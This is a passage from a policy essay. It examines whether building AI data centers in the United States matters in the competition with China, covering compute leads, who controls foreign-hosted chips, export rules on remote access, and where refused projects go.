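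Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs use it for the final training run and also to search for better methods. Researchers try many ideas, most of which fail, and have to test the promising ones again on larger models, so a lab with more chips can try more ideas.

A lab with a lot of compute may also be the only kind that can tell which ideas are good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed six times as much compute to match the transformer at about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 gives about 91 times. A lab that could run only the smallest experiment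 would have seen that the transformer was a useful improvement, but not how large its advantage became at greater scale.

If much algorithmic progress works this way, the contributions of algorithms and compute can't be cleanly separated. A better method is more useful to whoever has more chips. But once a lab with many chips has found the method and it becomes known, others can adopt it without repeating the search. This helps explain how a country with a seventh of the compute can stay only a few months behind.

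Compute also determines how many people can use a model. Moonshot's model, Kimi, was good enough to compete, but the company could not serve all the customers who wanted it. Moonshot published the weights, which let other companies run Kimi on their own machines. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American compute therefore helps Chinese developers too.

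The second half of premise 1 is therefore true only in a weak form. A country needs a lot of compute to stay near the front, but the evidence does not show that the country with the most compute gains a lead in proportion to its advantage in compute.

### What a few months are worth

If the American lead is three months and followers keep catching up, each advance gives the leader three months of exclusive use. During that time, a company can charge more for its model, and an intelligence agency can find flaws in software before its rivals do. After that, the leader needs another advance to regain the advantage. Even during those three months, customers may choose a cheaper model that is nearly as good. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and was only three points behind.

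The lead could matter far more if advantages compound. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI systems can do most AI research, each generation will build a better one, progress will accelerate and the leader's advantage can only grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that under these conditions "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

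If AI made research ten times as fast, a leader three months ahead would make what used to be 30 months of progress before the follower's research sped up at all. The leader's model could go from slightly better than the follower's to much better. But the follower would reach the same threshold three months later, and if its research then sped up equally, it would stay three months behind. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those three months to do something the follower could not undo, or if the follower sped up less.

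With less compute, the follower could well speed up less than the leader. Automated AI researchers run on chips, so a country with a seventh of the chips can run about a seventh as many researchers. This is the most convincing argument for Premise 1, although it depends on a degree of automation that AI research may not have reached.

Outsiders can't easily tell how close the companies are. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right that this information could help other developers, guarding its methods may protect its lead as effectively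 as another data center would.

The record so far looks more like catching up. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the leaders at its release in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. These figures show no sign of the leaders pulling away. Someone who expects compounding can answer that it has not started yet, and past data can't refute that. But the argument for building then rests on a forecast rather than on what has happened so far.

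Aschenbrenner suggested that part of a lead could also be used for safety. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own data. With a three-month lead, American labs could wait at such a limit for about three months before Chinese developers caught up, or longer if those developers agreed to wait too. More compute would give American labs more time only if it lengthened the lead. So far, the United States has had seven times China's compute and a lead of somewhere between two and ten months.

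## Does the place where a data center stands decide who controls it?

Premise 2 is that the country where compute is located controls it. This is roughly true of a steel mill, because the government can inspect, close or seize the mill and block exports of its steel. A data center is different because customers can use it from abroad. A laboratory in Shanghai can train a model on American-designed chips in Indonesia and then download the result. Indonesia, the United States and China each have some control in this case, so whether the premise is true depends on what "control" means.

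### Six kinds of control

People who talk about controlling a data center can mean any of these:

- Legal jurisdiction is the power to give orders that courts will enforce. The host country always has it, and the owner's home country often has some too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can make American cloud companies hand over data that they store abroad. China has similar laws for its own companies.
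- Physical access is the ability to enter the building, cut its power or carry out the servers.
- Ownership is the right to take the profits, sell the site and choose who runs it.
- Day-to-day operation is what *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) means by operational control, which includes observing the system, making decisions and acting on them. An operator can see which customers are connected and can disconnect them.
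- Supply is the power to refuse the next delivery of chips, along with spare parts and software updates. It does much less about chips that have already arrived.
- Remote use is the ability to run work on the machines over the internet. A customer may have nothing else, but it is enough to train a model.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) look at how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside. A data center near Paris that Amazon owns and fills with Nvidia chips is French by location but American by ownership and chip supplier. If Amazon sold it to a French company, only the chips would still be American.

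They applied this scheme to nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centers. Of these, 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Most countries therefore have none of this compute on their soil to control.

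Premise 2 is only about territory. The three levels are a clear improvement on it, but they leave out the customer, who matters a lot in the cases below.

### Four hard cases

Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, is the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled in May 2025. Its first 200 megawatts are due to open this year. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 builds the campus and American companies help operate it. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers get the compute. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources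 say* (2026).

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the builder. Americans supply the chips and help run them. If the American and Emirati governments fell out, the American companies could delete their models and Washington could stop further chip deliveries, but neither could prevent Emirati soldiers from keeping the chips already there, which might work for years.

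Chinese laboratories that rent chips in Southeast Asia use machines they neither own nor guard. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in the region. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 more. All of this was legal under US law when Tan wrote in May.

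An American cloud company can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it in an American data center. Moonshot then can't switch off that copy, take it back or read what users type into it, and American guards and courts protect the users' data. But Moonshot still has some influence over the model's answers, because its training shaped the weights.

Foreign investors own parts of the American buildout too. MGX of the UAE is a Stargate investor, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Investors can collect profits, sell their shares or refuse to put in more money. A large one may get a board seat and see confidential plans. But they can't defy an American court, and after a review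 by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the president can block or undo a foreign purchase that threatens national security.

| Case | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can seize it | Who could steal from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | The UAE; the operators | The UAE; the operators | The UAE | Staff, Emirati agencies, hackers |
| Chinese lab renting chips in Malaysia | Malaysia; the operator | Malaysia; the operator | Malaysia | Staff or hackers, who could copy the lab's model |
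| Chinese open-weight model in Ohio | The US; the operator | The US; the operator | The US | Staff or hackers, who could take users' data (the weights are public) |
| Foreign-owned data center in Ohio | The US; the operator; the owner, subject to contracts | The US; the operator; the owner, subject to contracts | The US | Staff, hackers, an investor with inside access |

In every row, the host country can switch off and seize the machines, so premise 2 is right about who can stop a data center. It is much less reliable about who benefits from one. China has no power over the chips in Malaysia, yet a Chinese laboratory takes away the model it trained on them.

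### Rules that follow the customer

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that US export controls kept from importing an advanced Nvidia chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had maintained since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

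A new rule, in force since November 19, narrows that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a US license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data center is, in Norway as well as Malaysia.

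The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that the US government uses in export controls. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would draw little more than one megawatt if each used as much power as a chip in Colossus. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, which are faster than H100s, would come to at least three times the limit. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because linked data centers count as one.

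The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that they will be diverted to unauthorized users. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt. Two identical data halls in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore face different rules if one belongs to Microsoft and the other to a local firm.

Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Washington's control through supply is limited. It can't easily turn off chips already installed in a data center in Johor, so it threatens to withhold future ones.

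The threat seems to be working. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said operators should comply with the rules. Days later, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. The Malaysian government then moved to tell data centers not to host or serve them, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, though better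 American defenses against copying models are also slowing it down.

So the United States can hold back a laboratory in Beijing by pressuring a landlord in Johor, without owning the land, the building or the chips. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2.

The rule may leave a gap inside the United States. Tan noted in May that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. A Chinese laboratory could therefore legally rent compute in Ohio. The November rule also works through exports and transfers abroad, so on its face it does not cover chips that never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House when Tan wrote, would let the government regulate rentals both in the United States and abroad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the aim but argues in *Remote Access Security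 Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

Chinese companies seem to have made little use of the American gap. Tan attributes this to US agencies having more legal and practical power to gather intelligence at home than abroad. If so, the Chinese companies think a data center's location matters, at least for who can spy on them.

### Selling the chips themselves

The US government has allowed China to buy some of the chips outright. After Trump's December 2025 announcement on the H200, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licenses and began to judge applications one by one. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2026), sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. Sellers must also show that the exports won't take manufacturing capacity away from American buyers. Chinese buyers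 must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

In July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By November, a congressional committee had found that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). All four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing.

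As of early December, US policy still allows Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China, but the company has stopped shipping them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. At Colossus's hardware cost of about $35,000 per chip, that would be around 70,000 chips. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products and gave no reason. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

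Critics say that such sales defeat the purpose of building at home. If compute decides the contest, each chip that goes to China reduces the advantage that a new data center in Ohio is supposed to provide. The approvals cover about four and a half times as many chips as Colossus had. If all of them arrived and each matched an H100, China's stock of roughly two million H100 equivalents would grow by almost half. An administration that approves those sales while asking a county to accept a data center because of China needs to explain how the two policies are consistent.

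Nvidia replies that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and every Nvidia sale is one that Huawei loses. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Sales also give Washington something to bargain with. Tan notes that the United States secured continued access to Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending some of its newer export controls.

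China may not let itself become dependent on American chips, which weakens this reply. Beijing has told its technology companies to use more Chinese chips, and Tan describes its response to the H200 offer as lukewarm. A buyer can also keep using the chips it already has while it develops its own. But if China buys few American chips, it gains little compute from them, so Beijing's reluctance weakens the critics' case as well as Nvidia's.

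The reply is also hard to reconcile with premise 2. If location decides control, China controls an H200 in a data center near Beijing. Nvidia argues that the United States still keeps some power over the buyer because it controls what comes next. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that the United States has power over a data center in Canada.

### Allies who worry about depending on America

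Allied governments use much the same reasoning, but they fear depending on the United States. American companies provide 75% of the world's cloud services, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), and more and more governments want "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity under their own control. The November rule will do little to reassure them, because a European company that fills a European data center with American chips now needs the US government's permission to rent much of it to a Chinese customer.

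The European Union's largest response is a plan for AI gigafactories, sites with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025 and later said it wanted up to five. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest. In January 2026 EU governments approved a legal change allowing the EU's supercomputing body to support the gigafactories. Five sites would have about 500,000 chips in total, two and a half times as many as Colossus had in March 2025.

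The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act also addresses ownership. It has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership as the work becomes more sensitive. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the aim is effectively to keep non-EU providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. This goes well beyond premise 2, since an Amazon data center in Frankfurt is on European soil but could still fail the ownership requirements.

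National programs are smaller. Japan opened ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer, in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, about 3% of the number in Colossus. Singapore has committed S$270 million to expanding its national supercomputing center and related training, and S$150 million to helping businesses get compute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists both programs. Under Hawkins and colleagues' scheme, Japan's machine is Japanese by territory and ownership, but its chips count as American. Europe's gigafactories will probably be in the same position because no European company makes comparable chips.

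The American firms Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have responded to demand for sovereignty by selling arrangements that give a country more say over its data and computers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" as the practical alternative to full sovereignty, with countries buying from several suppliers and relying on alliances to reduce the risk. This advice could also apply to the United States, which gets its chips from Taiwan and so is not self-sufficient either.

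### What location does protect

Location still matters. The weights of a finished model are a file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of perhaps months of work on very expensive machines. Someone inside the building can try things that a distant hacker can't, such as tampering with a server or tapping a cable. A host government can also pressure local staff. This was Anthropic's worry about training models in authoritarian countries, and it is reasonable.

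But hackers can attack a data center in Ohio over the internet or bribe its staff, just as they can in Abu Dhabi. Protecting model weights takes careful vetting, encryption and good network security wherever the building is. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addressed the risk more directly by creating an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

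The best evidence for premise 2 comes from war. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Export licenses and ownership contracts could not have protected Amazon's customers from this disruption. After the attacks, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials are considering adding air defenses, building halls underground, and replacing most of the single campus with a network of smaller sites. For the most sensitive data, they are considering building inside mountains.

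The US government's emergency powers also work best on data centers inside the country. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to put defense orders ahead of other orders. In a crisis, the government could use this power to claim computing time at data centers in Texas. It could give the same order to an American company with a data center in Norway, but the Norwegian government could oppose the order and cut off the data center's power.

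Building at home also gives the United States more lasting control. American influence over data centers in Malaysia depends on Nvidia's chips being much better than the alternatives. Tan warns that strict rules could push foreign operators toward Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export. If Huawei eventually catches up, Washington will lose much of its influence over data centers in Johor but will keep its full authority over those in Ohio.

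These are good reasons to keep certain work at home, such as running military systems and storing the weights of unreleased models. They matter far less for a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries, because a company can move it to another site if it loses one. Most of them also apply only to particular places abroad. A data center beside an air base within range of Iranian missiles is a bad place for a secret model, but Canada has the same chips and a much lower risk of attack.

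## What happens to a data center that is not built at home?

Premise 3 is a claim about what would happen if a data center were not built at home. When a county turns one down, the developer may build it in another county or state, in an allied country such as Canada, or in the Gulf. The developer may also get approval a year or two later, or give up. The slogan that China will build what Americans don't assumes that the refusal instead leaves China with more computing capacity.

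### Why the project does not move to China

A developer that loses a zoning vote in Ohio can't build the same data center in China instead. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the cost, and exporting the best chips to China requires a US license. The US government licenses some H200 sales to China but caps them based on the seller's US sales, so the cap would fall if American companies bought fewer H200s for lack of data centers. Lower US demand would make it easier for sellers to show that exports don't reduce the supply for American buyers, but Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

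China also has little use for the project. Its AI industry has enough electricity and buildings but is short of chips, and a vote against a data center in Ohio doesn't help Huawei make more of them. The shortage also weakens OpenAI's claim that uncommitted money would flow to Chinese-backed projects, because more money does little good if the chips aren't for sale.

Refusing a data center also does not usually leave chips without a building to go in. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that chips typically arrive at the end of construction, long after the zoning vote. By then, a company such as Microsoft can send its deliveries to whichever of its buildings is ready.

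China could still gain indirectly. If the United States ends up with less capacity than it would have had, China's relative position improves even if China builds nothing. American companies short of compute might also turn away customers in third countries, who could buy Chinese AI systems instead. China can't yet sell much computing capacity abroad because it has few chips to export, but a company in Brazil can run an open-weight Chinese model on chips it already owns. And the operator of a data center that moves overseas might rent capacity to Chinese laboratories, as operators in Southeast Asia have done, though the November export rule makes this harder.

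### One county or the whole country

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a county refuses a 1 GW data center that the developer would otherwise have built. There is an 80% chance that the developer builds it elsewhere in the United States, a 12% chance that it goes to an ally and an 8% chance that nobody builds it. Expected US capacity then falls from 1 GW to 0.8 GW. Expected capacity in allied countries rises by 0.12 GW, and expected world capacity falls by 0.08 GW. Chinese capacity does not rise, because none of the three outcomes adds to it.

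By the earlier rough estimates for chips and power, the AI chips in the United States draw about 20 GW. Losing 0.2 GW would reduce that by 1% and shrink the American lead over China from about 7.2 times to 7.1 times.

Under a national ban, the developer has no alternative site in the United States. The table also includes a case in which many places refuse data centers and the developer loses about half of its alternative sites.

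| Illustrative case | Another US site | Allied country | No construction | Expected change in US capacity per 1 GW refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One county refuses | 80% | 12% | 8% | −0.2 GW |
| Many places refuse | 40% | 35% | 25% | −0.6 GW |
| National ban | 0% | 60% | 40% | −1 GW |

For each gigawatt refused, the United States loses five times as much under a ban as when one county acts alone. A ban also stops every project at once. If it stopped the 50 GW that Anthropic wanted by 2028, the loss would be 250 times the loss from one county refusing one gigawatt.

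At that scale, China might gain capacity too. At these odds, 30 of the 50 GW would go abroad. If Chinese laboratories managed to rent a tenth of that, they would get 3 GW, the low end of the earlier estimate for all the AI chips in China. In the single-county case, a tenth of the capacity sent abroad is 12 MW. If American capacity stopped growing, China could start to close the gap, although its shortage of chips would make that slow.

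Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 that would halt the construction or upgrading of data centers of 20 megawatts or more nationwide until "strong national safeguards" are in place, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

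Singapore has tried something similar. It stopped approving data centers for three years from 2019, and investment moved to nearby Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, according to DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026). Chinese laboratories later rented American chips in Southeast Asia. This is about the best support for the idea that someone else will build the data center for China, but the shift took a nationwide ban, in a very small country.

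The 80% in the example depends on other places approving data centers. One county's refusal hardly matters, but if every county refused for that reason, the result would be close to a national ban. So the China argument is much more reasonable as advice to Congress than as a reason for one zoning board to approve a project.

The example also leaves out delay. If the replacement opens a year late, the United States lacks the full gigawatt for that year and an expected 0.2 GW after that. If the next two years will settle the contest, the delay matters more than the permanent loss.

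### Where the blocked projects went

Local opposition has stopped many projects, but the counts differ widely. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of 25 cancellations in 2025, four times as many as the year before, totaling 4.7 GW. *Beyond PUE* (2026) puts the 2025 total, including delays, at an estimated $156 billion.

Blocks, delays and cancellations became more frequent in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, twice as many as in the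 quarter before. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their value at $64 billion.

These figures are not directly comparable. If 16 was double the previous quarter's count, about eight projects stopped in the second quarter, but Data Center Watch counted 45 for that quarter. The most likely explanation is that most of the 45 were only delayed. Totals over longer periods also differ. BasisPoint Insight's *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (2026) gives at least $85 billion of cancellations over three years, while Gutierrez's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) gives $137 billion to $172 billion for a shorter period because it includes stalled projects.

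Gutierrez, who works for the consultancy Carbon Direct, examined 46 large projects that ran into trouble between January 2024 and May 2026. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a formal vote, another 14 stalled, and local boards formally denied seven. Withdrawing can keep a project alive. Google pulled out of a site in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the deciding vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of a year. Gutierrez records how each project stopped but not where the developer went next, so the evidence on destinations comes from individual cases.

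One of the 46 is Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025, the city council unanimously refused to annex the land, a step the developer, Beale Infrastructure, needed to get city water. Beale had other sites in reserve, AZ Luminaria (2025) reported, but didn't need them. Pima County had already approved the rezoning and the land sale, so Beale switched to a cooling system that needed no city water and went ahead on the same land, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Amazon, the planned operator, dropped out after the switch, and Beale had to look for another customer. The land sale closed on Christmas Eve. Two weeks later, the neighboring town of Marana approved the rezoning for a different data center, AZ Luminaria (2026) reported. One dataset counts Project Blue as a victory for its opponents, but the project was still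 on course to be built, a few months late.

Microsoft gave up a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but said it would look for another in the area and continue its projects in nearby Mount Pleasant and Kenosha, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. In January 2026, it won approval for 15 more data centers in Mount Pleasant (w.media, *Microsoft gains approval for 15 new data centers in Wisconsin*, 2026). In Florida, Palm Beach County refused in July to let a developer expand Project Tango into a large AI data center, but construction continued under approvals from 2016 (Lopez, *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*, 2026).

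Developers canceled other projects altogether. The Digital Gateway in Virginia would have covered 22 million square feet beside a Civil War battlefield. A state appeals court voided its rezonings, and the developer QTS abandoned it in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Energy Storage Solutions dropped a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, that summer. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) mentions investors' concerns as well as local resistance, so that project might have failed even without local opposition.

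Many proposed data centers would not be built even with local approval. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expects only about 10% of current projects to be built, according to Gizmodo. Developers often pursue several sites for each data center they need. If a typical proposal has a one in ten chance of being built even with the county's approval, the expected loss in the worked example falls from 0.2 GW to 0.02 GW.

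None of these accounts describes a project that left the United States, for China or anywhere else. The national totals don't suggest that projects are leaving in large numbers either. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations and moratoriums but reports that construction starts kept climbing. The four largest spenders raised their budgets during the year. By Epoch AI's count, the American share of newly acquired computing power was still rising in the first half of 2026, while opponents were blocking projects at a record rate.

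The rising share is weaker evidence than it looks. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a typical US project takes 24 months from approval to operation, so the chips companies installed in early 2026 went into buildings that counties had mostly approved by 2024. Refusals in 2026 may not affect the totals until 2028.

### Forecasts that power shortages would drive builders abroad

In January 2025, RAND, a policy research organization, forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. It warned that failure to fix bottlenecks "may compel U.S. companies to relocate AI infrastructure abroad", as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. IFP, a Washington think tank, said that AI firms were already looking abroad for energy, and that most training might have to happen outside the United States unless power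 generation grew faster. Its examples included a developer's proposal for a 5 GW campus in Brazil and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42.

Nearly two years later, RAND's demand forecast looks plausible. The world's AI chips would draw about 30 GW at Colossus's power per chip, and a little more than one doubling would take that to 68 GW. The relocation has not happened on a large enough scale to noticeably lower the American share. Companies do build abroad, as with Stargate UAE, but they have added more at home.

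RAND's warning was conditional, so this doesn't prove it wrong. Companies stayed partly because some of them stopped waiting for the grid and put their own power plants on site. There also seem to be places left to build. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 American sites, mostly Department of Energy ones, and found moderate potential at most of them.

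Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offer the best estimate of how much delay would send builders elsewhere. With their colleague Tawil, they modeled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, not including China. The United States came second, behind the UAE. In the model, a year's delay cost an American data center $543 million, or about 5.5% of its value, which was more than the cost of doubling the price of electricity. The delay also dropped the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

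So if building took longer in the United States, the country could lose investment, mainly to friendly countries. But the model adds a year to the typical American project, whereas a developer that loses a vote in one county can still pick another American site with the usual timeline, and will compare that site with Finland. The model also counts time only after a project has its permits and assumes a state as welcoming as Texas, so its results don't directly measure the effect of a local refusal.

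### The strongest case for worrying

The most forceful defense of premise 3 does not claim that China gets the rejected data center. In *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, a July article from the Atlantic Council, Salo (2026) argues that the United States could lose the AI race by failing to build the infrastructure, even if its engineers stay ahead. Salo imagines a factory town losing a cluster of chip plants to Malaysia after a fight over a moratorium. In another scenario, set in 2030, an adversary uses AI to redirect its supply chain in hours while the American military waits for compute delayed by permit battles. The Daily Signal's *America Won’t Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* (2026) makes a similar case and suggests that a lead of even six months could be decisive.

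Salo's scenarios are hypothetical, and the one about Malaysia concerns chip factories, which are a separate problem from data centers. In the military scenario, the armed forces have to wait for new data centers, but the president could use the Defense Production Act to put them ahead of commercial customers at existing ones. Salo's evidence from actual projects includes the $130 billion of projects from early 2026, many of which opponents only delayed, and a canceled $12 billion campus in Wisconsin. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) describes what appears to be the same campus, which the village turned down despite unusually generous promises. Microsoft won approval for its 15 extra data centers in Wisconsin that year.

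Former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, call outright data center bans "an existential threat to American competitiveness and national security" in *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (Roll Call, September 2026). They write, "A ban here does not stop AI from being built", and warn that communities will forfeit jobs and tax revenue. The threat they describe arises only if "here" means the whole country. If it means one town, the data center probably goes to another town, and national security hardly suffers.

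Other supporters of building data centers also expect projects to stay in the United States. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) say in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* that moratoriums drive projects to places such as Texas and Florida. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns in Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* that states with moratoriums may lose investment to "surrounding areas". The risk of losing projects this way is a good reason for a state to think twice about a moratorium, but it doesn't involve China.

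Chambliss and Conrad also point to China's plans to build a $1.4 trillion AI industry and double its data center capacity by 2030, but China can pursue those plans whatever Georgia's counties decide. Their better evidence is that more than 300 communities in 44 states have adopted moratoriums or bans, including one in five counties in Georgia. New York has halted permits for large data centers, and Texas has paused new grid connections while regulators audit the backlog. If rejected projects are expected to go to Texas, that pause matters more than most local bans. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) adds that governments from Alaska to Florida are now restricting data centers before anyone proposes one. These restrictions could be lowering the 80% chance of finding another American site.

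The loss so far looks manageable. Only 15 of the projects in Gutierrez's dataset had a published capacity, totaling 8.2 GW, about a sixth of Anthropic's 50 GW target. If four-fifths of that capacity found another American site, the permanent loss would be about 1.6 GW, though the true loss must be higher because most of the projects published no capacity. Fortune (2026) estimated in May that blocked projects equaled 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies, and reported that Moody's considered the chip shortage a tighter limit than local opposition. As long as chips are scarcer than sites, a company that loses a site can install the same chips elsewhere. If chips become plentiful while more states follow New York, each refusal will reduce the country's computing capacity by a larger amount.

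## What a government backstop is, who bears its cost and how earlier ones turned out

Premise 4 is that private money and existing rules will not deliver enough data centers in time. If the shortage is of money, one possible remedy is a backstop, a government's advance promise to bear some of the losses if an investment fails. Sarah Friar of OpenAI raised the idea in November 2025, saying it "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against each project, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. A backstop has both effects because taxpayers take on risk that lenders would otherwise bear, so its merits depend on what taxpayers get in return.

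### Seven forms of support

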